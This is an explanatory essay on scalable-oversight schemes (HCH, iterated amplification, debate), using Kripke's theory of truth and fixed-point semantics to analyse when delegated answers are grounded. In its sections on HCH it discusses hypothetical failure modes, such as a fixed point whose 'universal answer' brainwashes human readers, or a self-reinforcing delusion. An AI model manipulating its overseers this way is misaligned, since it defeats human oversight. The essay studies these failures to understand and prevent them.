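# Grounded and ungrounded answers in recursive AI delegation

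## What is an ungrounded answer, and how can delegation produce one?

In a recursive delegation scheme, an agent, human or machine, answers a question by putting further questions to copies of itself or to other agents, which may do the same. AI safety researchers have proposed several such schemes, mostly to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check alone. Many of the answers these schemes produce ultimately rest on an observation someone made, but some do not. The simplest example of an answer without that basis involves no AI.

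Suppose a manager has to say whether a bridge is safe and asks a deputy. The deputy doesn't know either and asks the manager. Each then reports what the other said. If the manager reports "safe", so does the deputy, and the two agree. They could equally agree on "unsafe", since each report depends only on the other and nobody has looked at the bridge. The question is *ungrounded*, in a sense that philosophers worked out in the 1970s for sentences about truth. Whichever verdict the pair reaches is a *self-justifying answer*, one that holds only because it has already been given.

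### HCH, iterated amplification and debate

The general problem behind these schemes is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than the system does.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is a hypothetical process that involves no training. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, with no built-in end. The aim is to define what a person would conclude with unlimited help from equally careful people. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, illustrated the intended use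 with a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove but could if three lemmas held. Hugh sends each lemma to a separate copy, each copy splits its lemma further, and the proofs are passed back up. How hard a problem HCH could solve is a matter of guesswork. Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, with ten queries and one day's thinking each (about 1.1 billion person-days), could solve a problem about as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, but he warned that most people are less optimistic.

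Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training method called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, picks out useful subquestions, puts each of them to a copy of the current model, and composes an answer from the replies. The model learns to predict these answers, and the improved model becomes the assistant for the next round. At first the model's replies are random, so in effect it learns from the person alone. Later it can handle simple questions, and then questions that the person builds out of simple ones. The hope is to reach tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, where no single person can demonstrate the right behaviour or judge it on sight. The experiments covered only five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point graph, and used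 a hard-coded procedure in place of the person. The method solved them, but that leaves open whether people can split up real problems in this way. As of October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

In debate, a rival AI checks each answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game in which two AI agents receive a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against each other, and each tries only to win. In an example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes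 only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that a person can assess, rather than survey every possible destination. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. Debate involves delegation when the debaters break a hard claim into smaller ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form called naive recursive debate, in which one debater splits the question into subquestions and commits to an answer for each, the opponent picks one of those answers to attack, and the debate starts over on that one.

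### Answers that agree with each other

The agreement between the manager and the deputy is an example of what mathematicians call a fixed point. An answer table lists every question with its answer, or with "undefined" if it has none. To test a table, the agents answer every question again, reading the reply from the table whenever they would consult someone. If this produces an identical table, the original is a fixed point.

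The table for the bridge has only two entries, the manager's verdict and the deputy's. It is a fixed point if both entries are "safe" or both are "unsafe". If one is "safe" and the other "unsafe", it is not a fixed point, because each person copies the other and the entries swap every round. The table with both entries undefined is also a fixed point, since copying a blank gives a blank. It is the *least* fixed point in the formal theory, which gives it special standing because it contains no verdict that nobody has worked out.

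HCH is a fixed-point condition, since the machine's answers have to match the answers Hugh gives while using the machine. Iterated amplification aims at the same condition. If a model learned to imitate perfectly the person it assists, its answers would be exactly those of that person consulting the model, which is the definition of HCH. But the condition doesn't guarantee that only one machine meets it. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out under Christiano's post that HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes any human who reads it into returning the same answer, and such a machine would satisfy the definition. paulfchristiano conceded the general point that if the queries aren't well-founded (roughly, if chains of consultation can go on forever), choosing the human does not determine what HCH is. A whole class of solutions fits, and excluding a bad one takes further work.

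### Where does the chain of sentences end?

Ordinary talk about truth has the same structure. Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) considers sentences that describe other sentences as true or false. To check such a sentence, we look at the sentences it is about. If some of those also mention truth, we look at the sentences they are about, and so on. The original sentence is grounded if this search ends in sentences that do not mention truth, like "snow is white", and these determine whether the original is true. Otherwise it is ungrounded. Others had used the word "grounded" before, but Kripke believed his definition was the first rigorous one.

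We can also search from the bottom up. Kripke imagines a learner who has never met the word "true". The learner knows that snow is white, and is told that we may call a sentence true exactly when we may assert it. The learner can then say that "snow is white" is true. If a newspaper printed "snow is white", the learner can also say that the newspaper printed something true, and then that this remark is true. More and more sentences get a verdict this way, and the grounded sentences are those that eventually get one.

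"This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller, never gets a truth value, because checking it only leads back to the same sentence. If we suppose it is true, things are as it says, and if we suppose it is false, they are not, so neither supposition creates a conflict. Kripke mentions longer versions. In one, two sentences each say that the other is true, which matches the manager and the deputy exactly. In another, each sentence in an endless series says that the next one is true, which corresponds to a line of delegates who all pass the question down.

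The liar, "this sentence is false", is also ungrounded, but it fails differently. If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so it can't consistently be either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives a version with two speakers, in which Max says that Agnes's claim is true and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. The same thing happens in the bridge example if the deputy distrusts the manager and always reports the opposite, while the manager still repeats the deputy. If the manager says "safe", the deputy says "unsafe", so the manager has to say "unsafe". Starting from "unsafe" leads back to "safe" in the same way. The only fixed point is the one where both answers are blank.

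Kripke uses the word "paradoxical" only for sentences like the liar, which have no value in any fixed point. The truth-teller is true in some fixed points and false in others, and he calls the choice between them arbitrary. The truth-teller is probably the worse problem for anyone who runs a delegation scheme. A liar-like loop tends to be easy to notice because the answer flips whenever someone recomputes it, but a truth-teller-like loop can settle on a verdict that looks like any other from outside.

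### Groundedness depends on the facts

Ungrounded sentences can't be identified by their wording and banned. Kripke shows this with an example from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, formerly President Nixon's White House counsel, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's remark, so from their wording the two assertions seem to form a loop.

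Suppose, though, that Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate, and that it was true. Then both sentences are grounded. Nixon's claim is false, and we know this without having assessed Dean's claim about Nixon. Dean's claim is then true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false, and false otherwise.

Kripke adds that nothing guarantees this. It fails, for example, if the two sentences stay the same but every *other* statement either man made about Watergate was false. Each man's claim is then true exactly if the other's is false. Either Dean is right and Nixon is wrong, or the reverse, and nothing decides between the two possibilities. The sentences are now ungrounded, even though their wording hasn't changed.

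Ordinary remarks can be paradoxical if the facts line up a certain way. Suppose Jones's only assertion about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. Then Jones's assertion is true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that no syntactic or semantic "sieve" will remove the paradoxical cases and keep the rest, so people who talk about truth risk paradox and may not know it.

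Delegation carries the same risk. The answer to "Is the bridge safe?" is grounded if the deputy drives out and looks, but ungrounded if the deputy phones the manager, and the question alone doesn't show which the deputy will do. The definition of HCH doesn't settle this either, since it lets Hugh use the machine in any way he likes. As Vaniver noted in a comment on the post, a Hugh who passes on every question unchanged creates an infinite chain of delegation in which no one does any work, whereas a Hugh who answers what he can and splits up the rest will, it seems, make progress. Vaniver also noted that longer loops are possible, in which question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Such a loop can form even if no one in it acts foolishly, because each person sees only one step.

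People who build software agents today also know about the tower. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, a company paper on memory for coding agents, warn that an agent may hand its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, which does the same in turn, so that no agent ever does the work. Their system has a guard against this, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests, so the paper is evidence that engineers take the hazard seriously, but not of how common it is. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learns through training when to delegate to copies of itself, how to word the subtasks and how to combine the results. Which questions are grounded for such a model depends on what it learned, and could change with the next round of training.

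A loop somewhere in the tree doesn't always make the final answer ungrounded. Kripke points out that "all the sentences in this class are true" is false, and grounded, as soon as one sentence in the class is false, even if some of the others are ungrounded. Similarly, if a manager asks two deputies whether they know of any crack in the bridge, and one has found a crack, the manager has a grounded answer even if the other deputy's answer is circular.

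### Stopping, groundedness and truth

Whether a delegation finishes, whether its answer is grounded and whether its answer is true are separate questions, so a delegation that returns an answer may still have gone wrong. Suppose the bridge does have a dangerous crack.

| What happens | Does it stop? | Is the answer grounded? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy inspects the bridge, finds the crack and reports "unsafe" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
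| The deputy inspects the bridge, misses the crack and reports "safe" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The deputy copies "unsafe" from the manager's memo, which the manager had copied from the deputy | Yes | No | Yes |
| The manager and the deputy phone each other forever | No | No | There is no answer |
| One report of a crack would satisfy the manager, who first phones a deputy who never stops phoning back, and so never reaches the one who found it | No | Yes | Yes, but it never arrives |

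The third row matters most for AI. Looking up a stored answer is quick, even when the question is circular. Iterated amplification always works this way. As Christiano and colleagues explain, each round of training performs only one step of decomposition. The person asks the current model questions, gets immediate replies, and composes an answer. No chain of questions can run forever, so every question gets an answer, even when the person merely repeats what the model said and the model learned it from the person. The process stops whether or not its answers are grounded, so stopping is not evidence of groundedness.

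How to classify the last row depends on how the system runs. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines a language model that calls itself on subtasks and waits for each reply before continuing. Under this definition, the model's output is undefined if any call never returns. A system built that way would wait forever for the first deputy, even though the second has all the evidence needed. The order of the calls could be treated as part of the manager's rule for answering, in which case the answer would count as ungrounded. Either classification is acceptable as long as it is clear which rule is meant.

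The second row marks a difference between sentences and delegates. Kripke's process starts from sentences such as "snow is white", whose truth depends on the world. A delegation scheme starts from whatever its agents say when they consult nobody, which may be false, so a grounded answer can still be wrong. If Hugh is convinced that rust never weakens steel, HCH will contain many grounded but wrong answers about bridges. Hugh may also reach a wrong answer by combining correct replies badly.

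Kriener (2014), in *Groundedness, Its Logic and Metaphysics*, makes the related complaint that the formal notion of groundedness is easy to satisfy. If any collection of numbers "generates" its sum, then 28 is grounded in 2, 4 and 7, because 2 + 4 + 7 = 13, 2 + 4 = 6, 2 + 7 = 9, and 13 + 6 + 9 = 28. Nobody learns anything about 28 from this. For Kriener, the grounded truths of Kripke's theory are interesting because each step tracks a real relation, in which one truth holds in virtue of others. On that view, a grounded answer from a delegation scheme deserves about as much trust as its starting points and steps.

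Bad starting points can also do more damage than their number suggests. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a training process in which the debaters must learn which answers are right from verdicts alone. They show that for any number *d* above 1, there are learning problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a flawless judge, but every learner makes at least some constant times *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, *k* wrong labels cause roughly *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. The debate results are for worst cases constructed by the proof, and typical problems may well lead to fewer mistakes. None of these cases involves a loop, since the judge looks at every debate and gets *k* of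 them wrong.

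## How are the answers of a recursive scheme defined?

The bridge example has only two questions, so anyone can find its fixed points by trying every combination of answers. A scheme with thousands of questions needs a general method. The one Kripke used for sentences also works for delegates, and seven yes/no questions are enough to show how. Suppose the agents, who may all be copies of one agent, follow these rules:

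- Q1: say yes, without asking anyone.
- Q2: ask Q1 and repeat the reply.
- Q3: ask Q3 again and repeat the reply.
- Q4: ask Q4 again and give the opposite of the reply.
- Q5: ask Q6 and repeat the reply.
- Q6: ask Q5 and repeat the reply.
- Q7: ask Q7 again, wait for the reply, then say yes whatever it was.

Q3 is the truth-teller in the form of a question, Q4 is the liar, and Q5 and Q6 are the manager and the deputy. Q7 is a new case, in which the agent waits for a reply but would say yes whatever the reply was.

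### The one-step operator

An answer table for these questions assigns each one "yes", "no" or "undefined", so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible tables. "Undefined" is not a third verdict, and no agent can give it as a reply. Kripke likewise insists that "undefined" is not an extra truth value for sentences. In a comment under paulfchristiano's post on HCH, Vaniver suggests that Hugh could report that he didn't know how to make progress on a subproblem, but that report would be an ordinary answer, which the Hugh who asked could read and act on.

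The one-step operator *F* turns a table *T* into a new table *F*(*T*). To find the new entry for a question, we run its agent, answering its consultations from *T*. If the agent finishes, its answer is the new entry. If it asks a question whose entry in *T* is blank, or never finishes for some other reason, the new entry is "undefined".

Suppose *T* has "no" for Q1, "yes" for Q3, Q4 and Q5, and blanks elsewhere. In *F*(*T*), Q1 gets "yes" because its agent never looks at the table. Q2 gets "no" because its agent copies *T*'s mistaken entry for Q1. Q3 keeps its "yes", Q4 changes to "no", and Q6 gets "yes" from Q5. Q5 becomes blank because Q6 was blank, and Q7 stays blank. A fixed point is a table with *F*(*T*) = *T*. Here *F*(*T*) differs from *T*, so *T* is not a fixed point.

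Programming-language theory uses the same device to define what a recursive program means. *Abstract Compilation as Abstraction of Operator Semantics, applied to Cost Analysis* (2026) describes the classical treatment, which constructs an operator that performs a single step of the recursion and takes its least fixed point as the program's meaning. The paper argues for continuing to study the operator itself after the fixed point is known. This is useful for delegation because *F* distinguishes Q3 from Q4, which are both blank in the least fixed point.

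### Why new entries never undo old answers

One table *extends* another if it keeps all of the other's filled entries and possibly fills some of its blanks. Changing a blank to "yes" extends a table, but changing "no" to "yes" doesn't, because it replaces a filled entry.

The operator is *monotone* with respect to this ordering, which means that if *T'* extends *T*, then *F*(*T'*) extends *F*(*T*). If an agent reaches an answer working from *T*, every reply it received came from a filled entry, and *T'* has the same entry in the same place. Working from *T'*, the agent therefore gets the same first reply, asks the same second question, and so on until it reaches the same answer. The extra entries in *T'* can only affect agents that got stuck working from *T*, by letting them continue.

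The argument makes two assumptions. The agent has to be deterministic, so that the same replies always lead to the same behaviour. It also must not be able to see a blank. An agent that said "no" whenever a reply was missing could switch to "yes" once the reply arrived, and then more entries would undo an old answer. (Such agents turn up in schemes that cut off delegation at a fixed depth.)

The construction depends on *F* preserving the ordering of answers by information. *F* does not preserve the ordering by truth, which ranks "yes" above "no". Raising the entry for Q4 from "no" to "yes" lowers the next entry for Q4 from "yes" to "no". *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood* (Fitting 1994) compares the two orderings for Kripke's theory and likewise finds that negation disrupts the ordering by truth but not the ordering by information. Kripke calls monotonicity in the information ordering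 crucial for everything that follows.

### Filling the table from nothing

The process starts with the table *T*₀, in which every entry is undefined, and applies *F* repeatedly. The first round fills in "yes" for Q1. The second fills in "yes" for Q2, whose agent can now read the entry for Q1. The third changes nothing, so the process ends. The agents for Q3, Q4 and Q7 read their own entries, and the agents for Q5 and Q6 read each other's, so these five entries stay undefined.

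This works for any monotone operator. *T*₁ extends *T*₀, because every table extends the empty one. By monotonicity, *T*₂ = *F*(*T*₁) extends *F*(*T*₀) = *T*₁, then *T*₃ extends *T*₂, and so on. So once an entry is filled, it never changes. If there are finitely many questions, the process settles after at most as many rounds as there are questions, because each round before then fills at least one blank. The final table is a fixed point, because another round does not change it.

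The final table is also the least fixed point. Let *S* be any fixed point. *S* extends the empty table *T*₀. If *S* extends *T*ₙ, then *F*(*S*), which is *S*, extends *F*(*T*ₙ), which is *T*ₙ₊₁. By induction, *S* extends the final table, so every fixed point contains all the grounded answers. All the consistent sets of answers a scheme could arrive at, whether by luck or by training, therefore agree about Q1 and Q2.

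The *rank* of a grounded question is the round in which it first gets its answer. Q1 has rank 1 and Q2 has rank 2, while an ungrounded question has no rank. If an agent waits for each reply before it goes on, the rank of its question is one more than the highest rank among the questions the agent consults, or 1 if the agent consults none. Rank therefore measures the longest chain of consultations, not the amount of work. A question has rank 2 even if its agent consults a thousand experts, provided that each expert answers directly.

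Kripke calls rank "level", and his levels start at 0 for sentences that don't mention truth. He stresses that the facts determine a sentence's level, so the same wording could have a different level if the facts were different. For example, a sentence might say that certain other sentences are untrue. If those sentences have levels 2, 4 and 13, and all are false so that every one has to be checked, the first sentence has level 14.

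When there are infinitely many questions, finitely many rounds may not be enough to reach the least fixed point. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) sets out how many are needed. Finitely many rounds suffice on a finite ordering. On an infinite one, a *continuous* operator reaches its least fixed point as the limit of rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, but an operator that is only monotone may need to continue after infinitely many rounds, into transfinite stages. Kripke's construction needs these stages because one sentence can be about infinitely many others. For example, a series might begin with "snow is white" and continue with the claim that this is true, the claim that *that* is true, and so on. The sentence "everything in this series is true" can get a value only after all the finite stages, because at each of them some member of the series is still unsettled.

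### The version for agent systems

Delegation schemes avoid that complication because a delegate can't send others infinitely many questions and still finish. Yang and colleagues show this for systems built from language models. They describe such a system as a set of scaffolds and a set of generators. A scaffold is a fixed program that writes prompts, reads the outputs and determines the next step. The generators are the language models and tools it uses. A scaffold may also start a new run of itself or of another scaffold, and it pauses until that run returns.

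Each scaffold determines a *partial function* from strings to strings, defined only on inputs for which the run finishes. Together these functions form an answer table, with one entry for every combination of scaffold and input. Tables are ordered by extension, so a larger table keeps every defined entry of a smaller one and may define more. The one-step operator runs each scaffold once, sends its ordinary queries to the real generators, and takes replies to its recursive queries from the table. If the scaffold queries an undefined entry, the result of that run is undefined. Yang and colleagues specify that the scaffold never receives the mark "undefined" as a reply, a condition that monotonicity requires.

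Yang and colleagues then apply Kleene's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, a continuous operator on an ordering like this one has a least fixed point, and the rounds starting from the empty table converge to it. Their operator is continuous because a run that finishes has made only finitely many recursive queries, so all the replies it used were in the table after some finite number of rounds. Every grounded entry therefore has a finite rank, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. They define the system's behaviour as this least fixed point, rather than as any table that satisfies the equations.

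The theory treats each generator as a function, which always gives the same output for the same prompt. Language models that sample their words at random can give different outputs for the same prompt, so the theory applies directly only when the random choices are held fixed. Sampling again may change which questions are grounded.

When a computer actually carries out the recursive calls one after another, its run on a question halts exactly when the question is grounded. A run on a rank 1 question halts without making any recursive call. A run on a rank 5 question waits only for runs on questions of rank 4 or lower, so if those halt, it does too. Conversely, a run that halts has made finitely many calls, and we can fill in their answers from the innermost outwards, so the question is grounded.

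An example in their paper shows how an ungrounded question could arise in practice. A scaffold called Prover tries to prove a goal by getting a candidate proof from a model and handing it to a scaffold called Verifier. If Verifier finds the proof correct or wrong, it reports that. If the proof is incomplete, Verifier sends the missing subgoals back to Prover and reports "correct" only if Prover succeeds on all of them.

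Suppose the only candidate proof of a goal has one gap, and the gap is the goal itself. (Yang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions.) Prover then repeats whatever Verifier reports, and Verifier repeats whatever Prover reports, like Q5 and Q6. Their entries are consistent whether both are "correct" or both are "wrong". The least fixed point leaves both undefined, as it should, because a proof that assumes its own conclusion doesn't establish it. Even if Prover had a second, valid proof, it would never reach it, because it can't move on until Verifier returns a verdict on the first.

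If only finitely many inputs can come up, the number of rounds is also bounded. Each entry changes at most once, from undefined to defined, so the table settles after at most (number of scaffolds) × (number of inputs) rounds. Yang and colleagues use this bound to limit the computing time such systems could ever need. For two scaffolds that accept every string of up to 20 binary digits, including the empty one, the bound is 2 × 2,097,151 = 4,194,302 rounds. A long chain of questions, each consulting the one before it, fills only one entry per round and reaches the bound. More often the table settles sooner, as with the seven questions, which need two rounds out of a possible seven.

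If we simply run the scheme on Q3, it goes on forever, and however long we watch, we can't rule out that it will finish in the next minute. If we compute the table in rounds instead, we know that the remaining blanks are permanent once a whole round has changed nothing. This works only if each round finishes, which Yang and colleagues ensure by capping the memory of every run. The solver that produced the training data for their Go experiment works in much the same way, backwards from finished games.

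Unlike some formal models, *λ_A* (2026), a calculus for combining language-model agents, defines the result of a circular call. Each recursive call lowers a counter, and when the counter reaches zero, the call returns its own input. Under that rule, the agent for Q3 would eventually receive the text of Q3 as its reply and pass it on. The call always ends, but the text it returns is not a useful answer to Q3.

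### Eighteen fixed points

The least fixed point is only one of the 18 tables that *F* leaves unchanged. Q1 and Q2 must be "yes" in all of them. Q3 can be "yes", "no" or undefined, because its agent copies whatever is there. Q4 must be undefined, because its agent flips both "yes" and "no". Q5 and Q6 must match, so the pair has three options. Q7 can be undefined or "yes", but not "no", because its agent answers "yes" when it receives "no". That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 fixed points.

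There is no consistent way to answer all seven questions. Q4 alone prevents it, whatever the other six questions are. If Q4 is removed, 4 of the 64 ways to answer the other six are consistent. In these, Q3 can be "yes" or "no", Q5 and Q6 can both be "yes" or both be "no", and Q7 has to be "yes".

Kripke formally defines a sentence as grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and as paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. Applied to questions, these definitions give the following classes.

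| Question | Possible entries in a fixed point | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, Q2 | yes | Grounded |
| Q3 | undefined, yes, no | Ungrounded but not paradoxical |
| Q4 | undefined | Ungrounded and paradoxical |
| Q5, Q6 | undefined, yes, no (always the same for both) | Ungrounded but not paradoxical |
| Q7 | undefined, yes | Ungrounded but not paradoxical, with an intrinsic answer |

Kripke calls a fixed point "intrinsic", the term used in the last row, if it never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in some other fixed point. Two of the eighteen tables qualify, the least fixed point and the same table with "yes" added for Q7. Any table that answers Q3, or Q5 and Q6, conflicts with a table that has the opposite answer. An answer is intrinsic if it appears in some intrinsic fixed point, so Q7 has the intrinsic answer "yes" and Q3 has none. Kripke's example is the sentence "Either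 this sentence or its negation is true", which is ungrounded even though it is true in some fixed points and false in none.

Q7 shows that a question can have only one consistent answer and still be ungrounded. Consistency rules out "no", but it doesn't give the agent for Q7 any basis for answering. The agent waits for a reply that could only come from another copy of itself, which is also waiting.

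*Truth and Dependence* (Jiang, 2025) discusses a logic puzzle with the same feature. Each villager is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Villager A says, in effect, that exactly one of A and B is a knight. Villager B says that they are both of the same kind. If both were knights, A would be lying. If both were knaves, B would be telling the truth. If A were a knave and B a knight, A would be telling the truth. That leaves only the case where A is a knight and B is a knave, which is consistent.

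The solver finds this by listing all four combinations and eliminating three. Kripke's procedure would settle neither statement, because each depends on what both villagers are, and nothing is known about either at the start. Elimination requires someone outside the loop to compare complete sets of answers, which no single delegate does. Jiang builds a theory of truth on this kind of reasoning, in which only uniqueness matters, not groundedness. Intrinsic answers can be defined without settling whether a delegation scheme should accept them.

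An answer can be the only possible one without being intrinsic. Suppose another agent asks Q3, waits for the reply, and then says yes whatever the reply is. "Yes" is its only possible answer, but it gives this answer only in tables where Q3 has been filled in, and every way to fill in Q3 is arbitrary. Kripke gives the corresponding example with the sentence "*P* or not *P*", where *P* is the truth-teller.

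Computer scientists arrived at the same idea separately, as Fitting points out. Charguéraud, in *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator*, describes how Zohar Manna and Adi Shamir developed it for recursive programs in 1975, the year of Kripke's paper. They called a fixed point "generally consistent" if it agrees with every other fixed point wherever both are defined, and they proved that there is always a largest generally consistent fixed point, which they called "optimal". For the seven questions, it is the table with "yes" for Q1, Q2 and Q7. The theory seems to have had little influence on programming, probably, Charguéraud suggests, because no general procedure can compute optimal fixed points. Entering "yes" for Q7, for example, requires knowing all the other fixed points as well as running Q7's agent, and a scheme with infinitely many questions can have infinitely many fixed points.

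### An impatient agent grounds more questions

So far, every agent has waited for all the replies it requested. Suppose an eighth question, Q8, has two assistants, one of whom answers Q1 and the other Q3. The agent says yes if at least one assistant does, like the manager who needs only one report of a crack. If the agent waits for both replies before answering, Q8 is ungrounded, because the reply about Q3 never comes. If it answers yes as soon as it receives one yes, Q8 is grounded with rank 2.

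Only the rule for combining the assistants' replies has changed. Logicians name both rules after Stephen Kleene. Under the *weak* Kleene rules, a compound sentence has no truth value if any of its parts lacks one, so each assistant waits for all the replies it has to combine. Under the *strong* rules, "A or B" is true as soon as one side is true, and false only when both are false. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) notes that Kripke's construction normally uses the strong rules, though Kripke said that almost any rule would do if it keeps the operator monotone, and declined to recommend one.

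The rule for Q8 is monotone, because once one assistant has said yes, the answer is yes whatever the other says later. If an agent instead accepted the first *reply*, whether yes or no, its answer would depend on which assistant was faster when the two disagreed.

Kripke also considered a still more generous rule, *supervaluation*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had invented. Under this rule, a question gets an answer if every possible way to fill in the blanks leads to the same one. Q7 is then grounded, with rank 1, since its agent answers yes whether it gets "yes" or "no". Strong Kleene leaves Q7 ungrounded because it treats Q7 like the sentence "Q7 or not Q7", which becomes true only once one side is true, and both sides start out blank.

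The four cases below show how far the rules come apart. The last two adapt sentences that Jiang uses to compare them.

| Question | Wait for every reply (weak Kleene) | Accept the first yes (strong Kleene) | Try every way to fill the blanks (supervaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8: yes if Q1 or Q3 is yes | Ungrounded | Grounded | Grounded |
| Q7: yes, whatever Q7 is | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Grounded |
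| Q9: yes, whatever Q4 is | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Grounded |
| Q10: the same as Q11; Q11: yes if Q10 is yes or Q11 is no | Both ungrounded | Both ungrounded | Both ungrounded |

Q10 and Q11 restate Q7 as two questions. Q10 always matches Q11, so the rule for Q11 amounts to "yes if Q11 is yes or Q11 is no", and the only consistent entries are "yes" for both. But supervaluation considers every combination of entries, including "no" for Q10 and "yes" for Q11. With those entries, the agent for Q11 answers "no", so the combinations don't all give the same answers and both questions stay blank. Jiang objects that supervaluation is arbitrary if such a superficial change defeats it. This matters in practice because whether a loop through Q7 gets an answer could depend on whether one agent does the whole job or splits it with another.

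Q9 raises a different doubt, because supervaluation assigns it the answer "yes" even though Q4, the only question Q9 consults, has no consistent answer. This is fine if the content of Q4's reply makes no difference, but harder to accept if the agent was supposed to learn something from it.

The rules also differ in what a system must do to follow them. A scaffold that makes one call at a time finds the "yes" for Q8 only if it asks about Q1 before Q3. No fixed order of calls is safe in every case, because the first assistant called might never return. To follow the strong Kleene rule, a system has to run both assistants side by side. Supervaluation requires more, because someone has to work out what the agent would say after replies it hasn't received and may never receive.

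We therefore can't say whether a question is grounded until we specify how the agents treat unfinished consultations. Each rule in the table keeps every answer that the stricter rules give and may add others. For example, going from weak to strong Kleene can ground new questions, but it never reverses an answer that was already grounded.

### Which fixed point is HCH?

In this notation, HCH is defined by *F*(*T*) = *T*, where *F* describes how Hugh responds to what the machine tells him. The definition doesn't specify which fixed point *T* is, such as the least one. In 2018 cousin_it asked whether some of the solutions might be weird, and gave two examples. One was the brainwashing "universal answer", and the other was an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists and that a proof of this can't be communicated. Each Hugh would hear both claims from the next Hugh and repeat them, and the second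 claim would excuse the lack of a proof.

paulfchristiano's reply, that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the queries aren't well-founded, came with the remark that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer". This is right as a warning, though the seven questions show that it needs some qualification. If Hugh treats some question the way the agent for Q3 does, there are indeed several machines that fit the definition. If he treats it like Q4, no machine that always answers can fit. If he treats it like Q7, exactly one fits, even though the chain of consultations never ends. So endless chains make it possible for HCH to have many solutions or none, but they don't make it certain. In the other direction the guarantee is firm. If no chain goes on forever, and Hugh always finishes once he has his replies, then every question is grounded. The least fixed point then has no blanks,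 and since every other fixed point has to extend it, there isn't another.

Every fixed point contains all the grounded answers, which limits how strange the solutions can be. If Hugh can say what two plus two is without consulting the machine, the machine gives his answer in every solution, including the ones that cousin_it was worried about. The same is true of any answer he builds up from such answers. A machine that returned the universal answer to *every* question could exist only if Hugh consulted it about every question, even those he could easily answer alone. Brainwashing and shared delusions can therefore arise only on ungrounded questions. Nobody knows what share of questions would be ungrounded for a real person, and Hugh would rely on the machine most for the hard questions that HCH is meant to answer.

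One way to make HCH unique is to stipulate that it means the least fixed point, as Yang and colleagues do for their agents. Some descriptions of HCH come close to this. Rafael Harth, who commented on the post later, describes HCH as an infinitely large tree of humans, in which time stops for each person who asks a question until the tree below has computed the answer. If the tree below never finishes, that person stays frozen and the question stays blank. The stipulation rules out both of cousin_it's examples, unless some Hugh comes up with them unaided. It also loses the answer to Q7 and allows HCH to have no answer to some questions.

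cousin_it had a second worry, which no definition can remove. Nobody is going to build HCH by simulating a vast number of people, so in practice something else will have to approximate it, and cousin_it asked whether the approximation would lead to the right fixed point. A trained model gives some reply to every question anyone puts to it, Q3 and Q4 included. It has no way to leave an entry blank, so even a model that matches the least fixed point on every grounded question must get its replies to the others from somewhere else.

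## Which answers does training by iterated amplification reach?

A model can't leave an entry blank, so training has to begin from a full table of guesses. In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the guesses were random. Someone repeating their work today would probably start from a pretrained language model, whose replies are educated guesses, though many could still be wrong.

If the model imitated the assisted person perfectly on every question, each round of training would replace its table *S* with *F*(*S*), where *F* is the one-step operator. So we need to know what repeatedly applying *F* does to a table of guesses.

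### Wrong guesses don't survive on grounded questions

After *n* exact rounds, every question of rank *n* or less has its grounded answer, whatever the initial guesses were. The proof uses only monotonicity. Let *S*₀ be the table of guesses and *S*ₙ the table after *n* rounds. Let *T*₀ be the blank table and *T*ₙ the result of applying *F* to it *n* times. *S*₀ extends *T*₀ because *T*₀ has no entries. If *S*ₙ extends *T*ₙ, then *F*(*S*ₙ) extends *F*(*T*ₙ) by monotonicity, so *S*ₙ₊₁ extends *T*ₙ₊₁. By induction, *S*ₙ extends *T*ₙ for every *n*, and *T*ₙ contains the grounded answer to every question of rank *n* or less.

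Informally, an agent who consults nobody gives the same answer whatever is in the table, so one round corrects all the rank 1 entries. In the next round, agents who rely only on those entries receive the corrected answers, so their own entries are corrected too, and so on up the ranks. Nobody has to know which guesses were wrong or what rank a question has.

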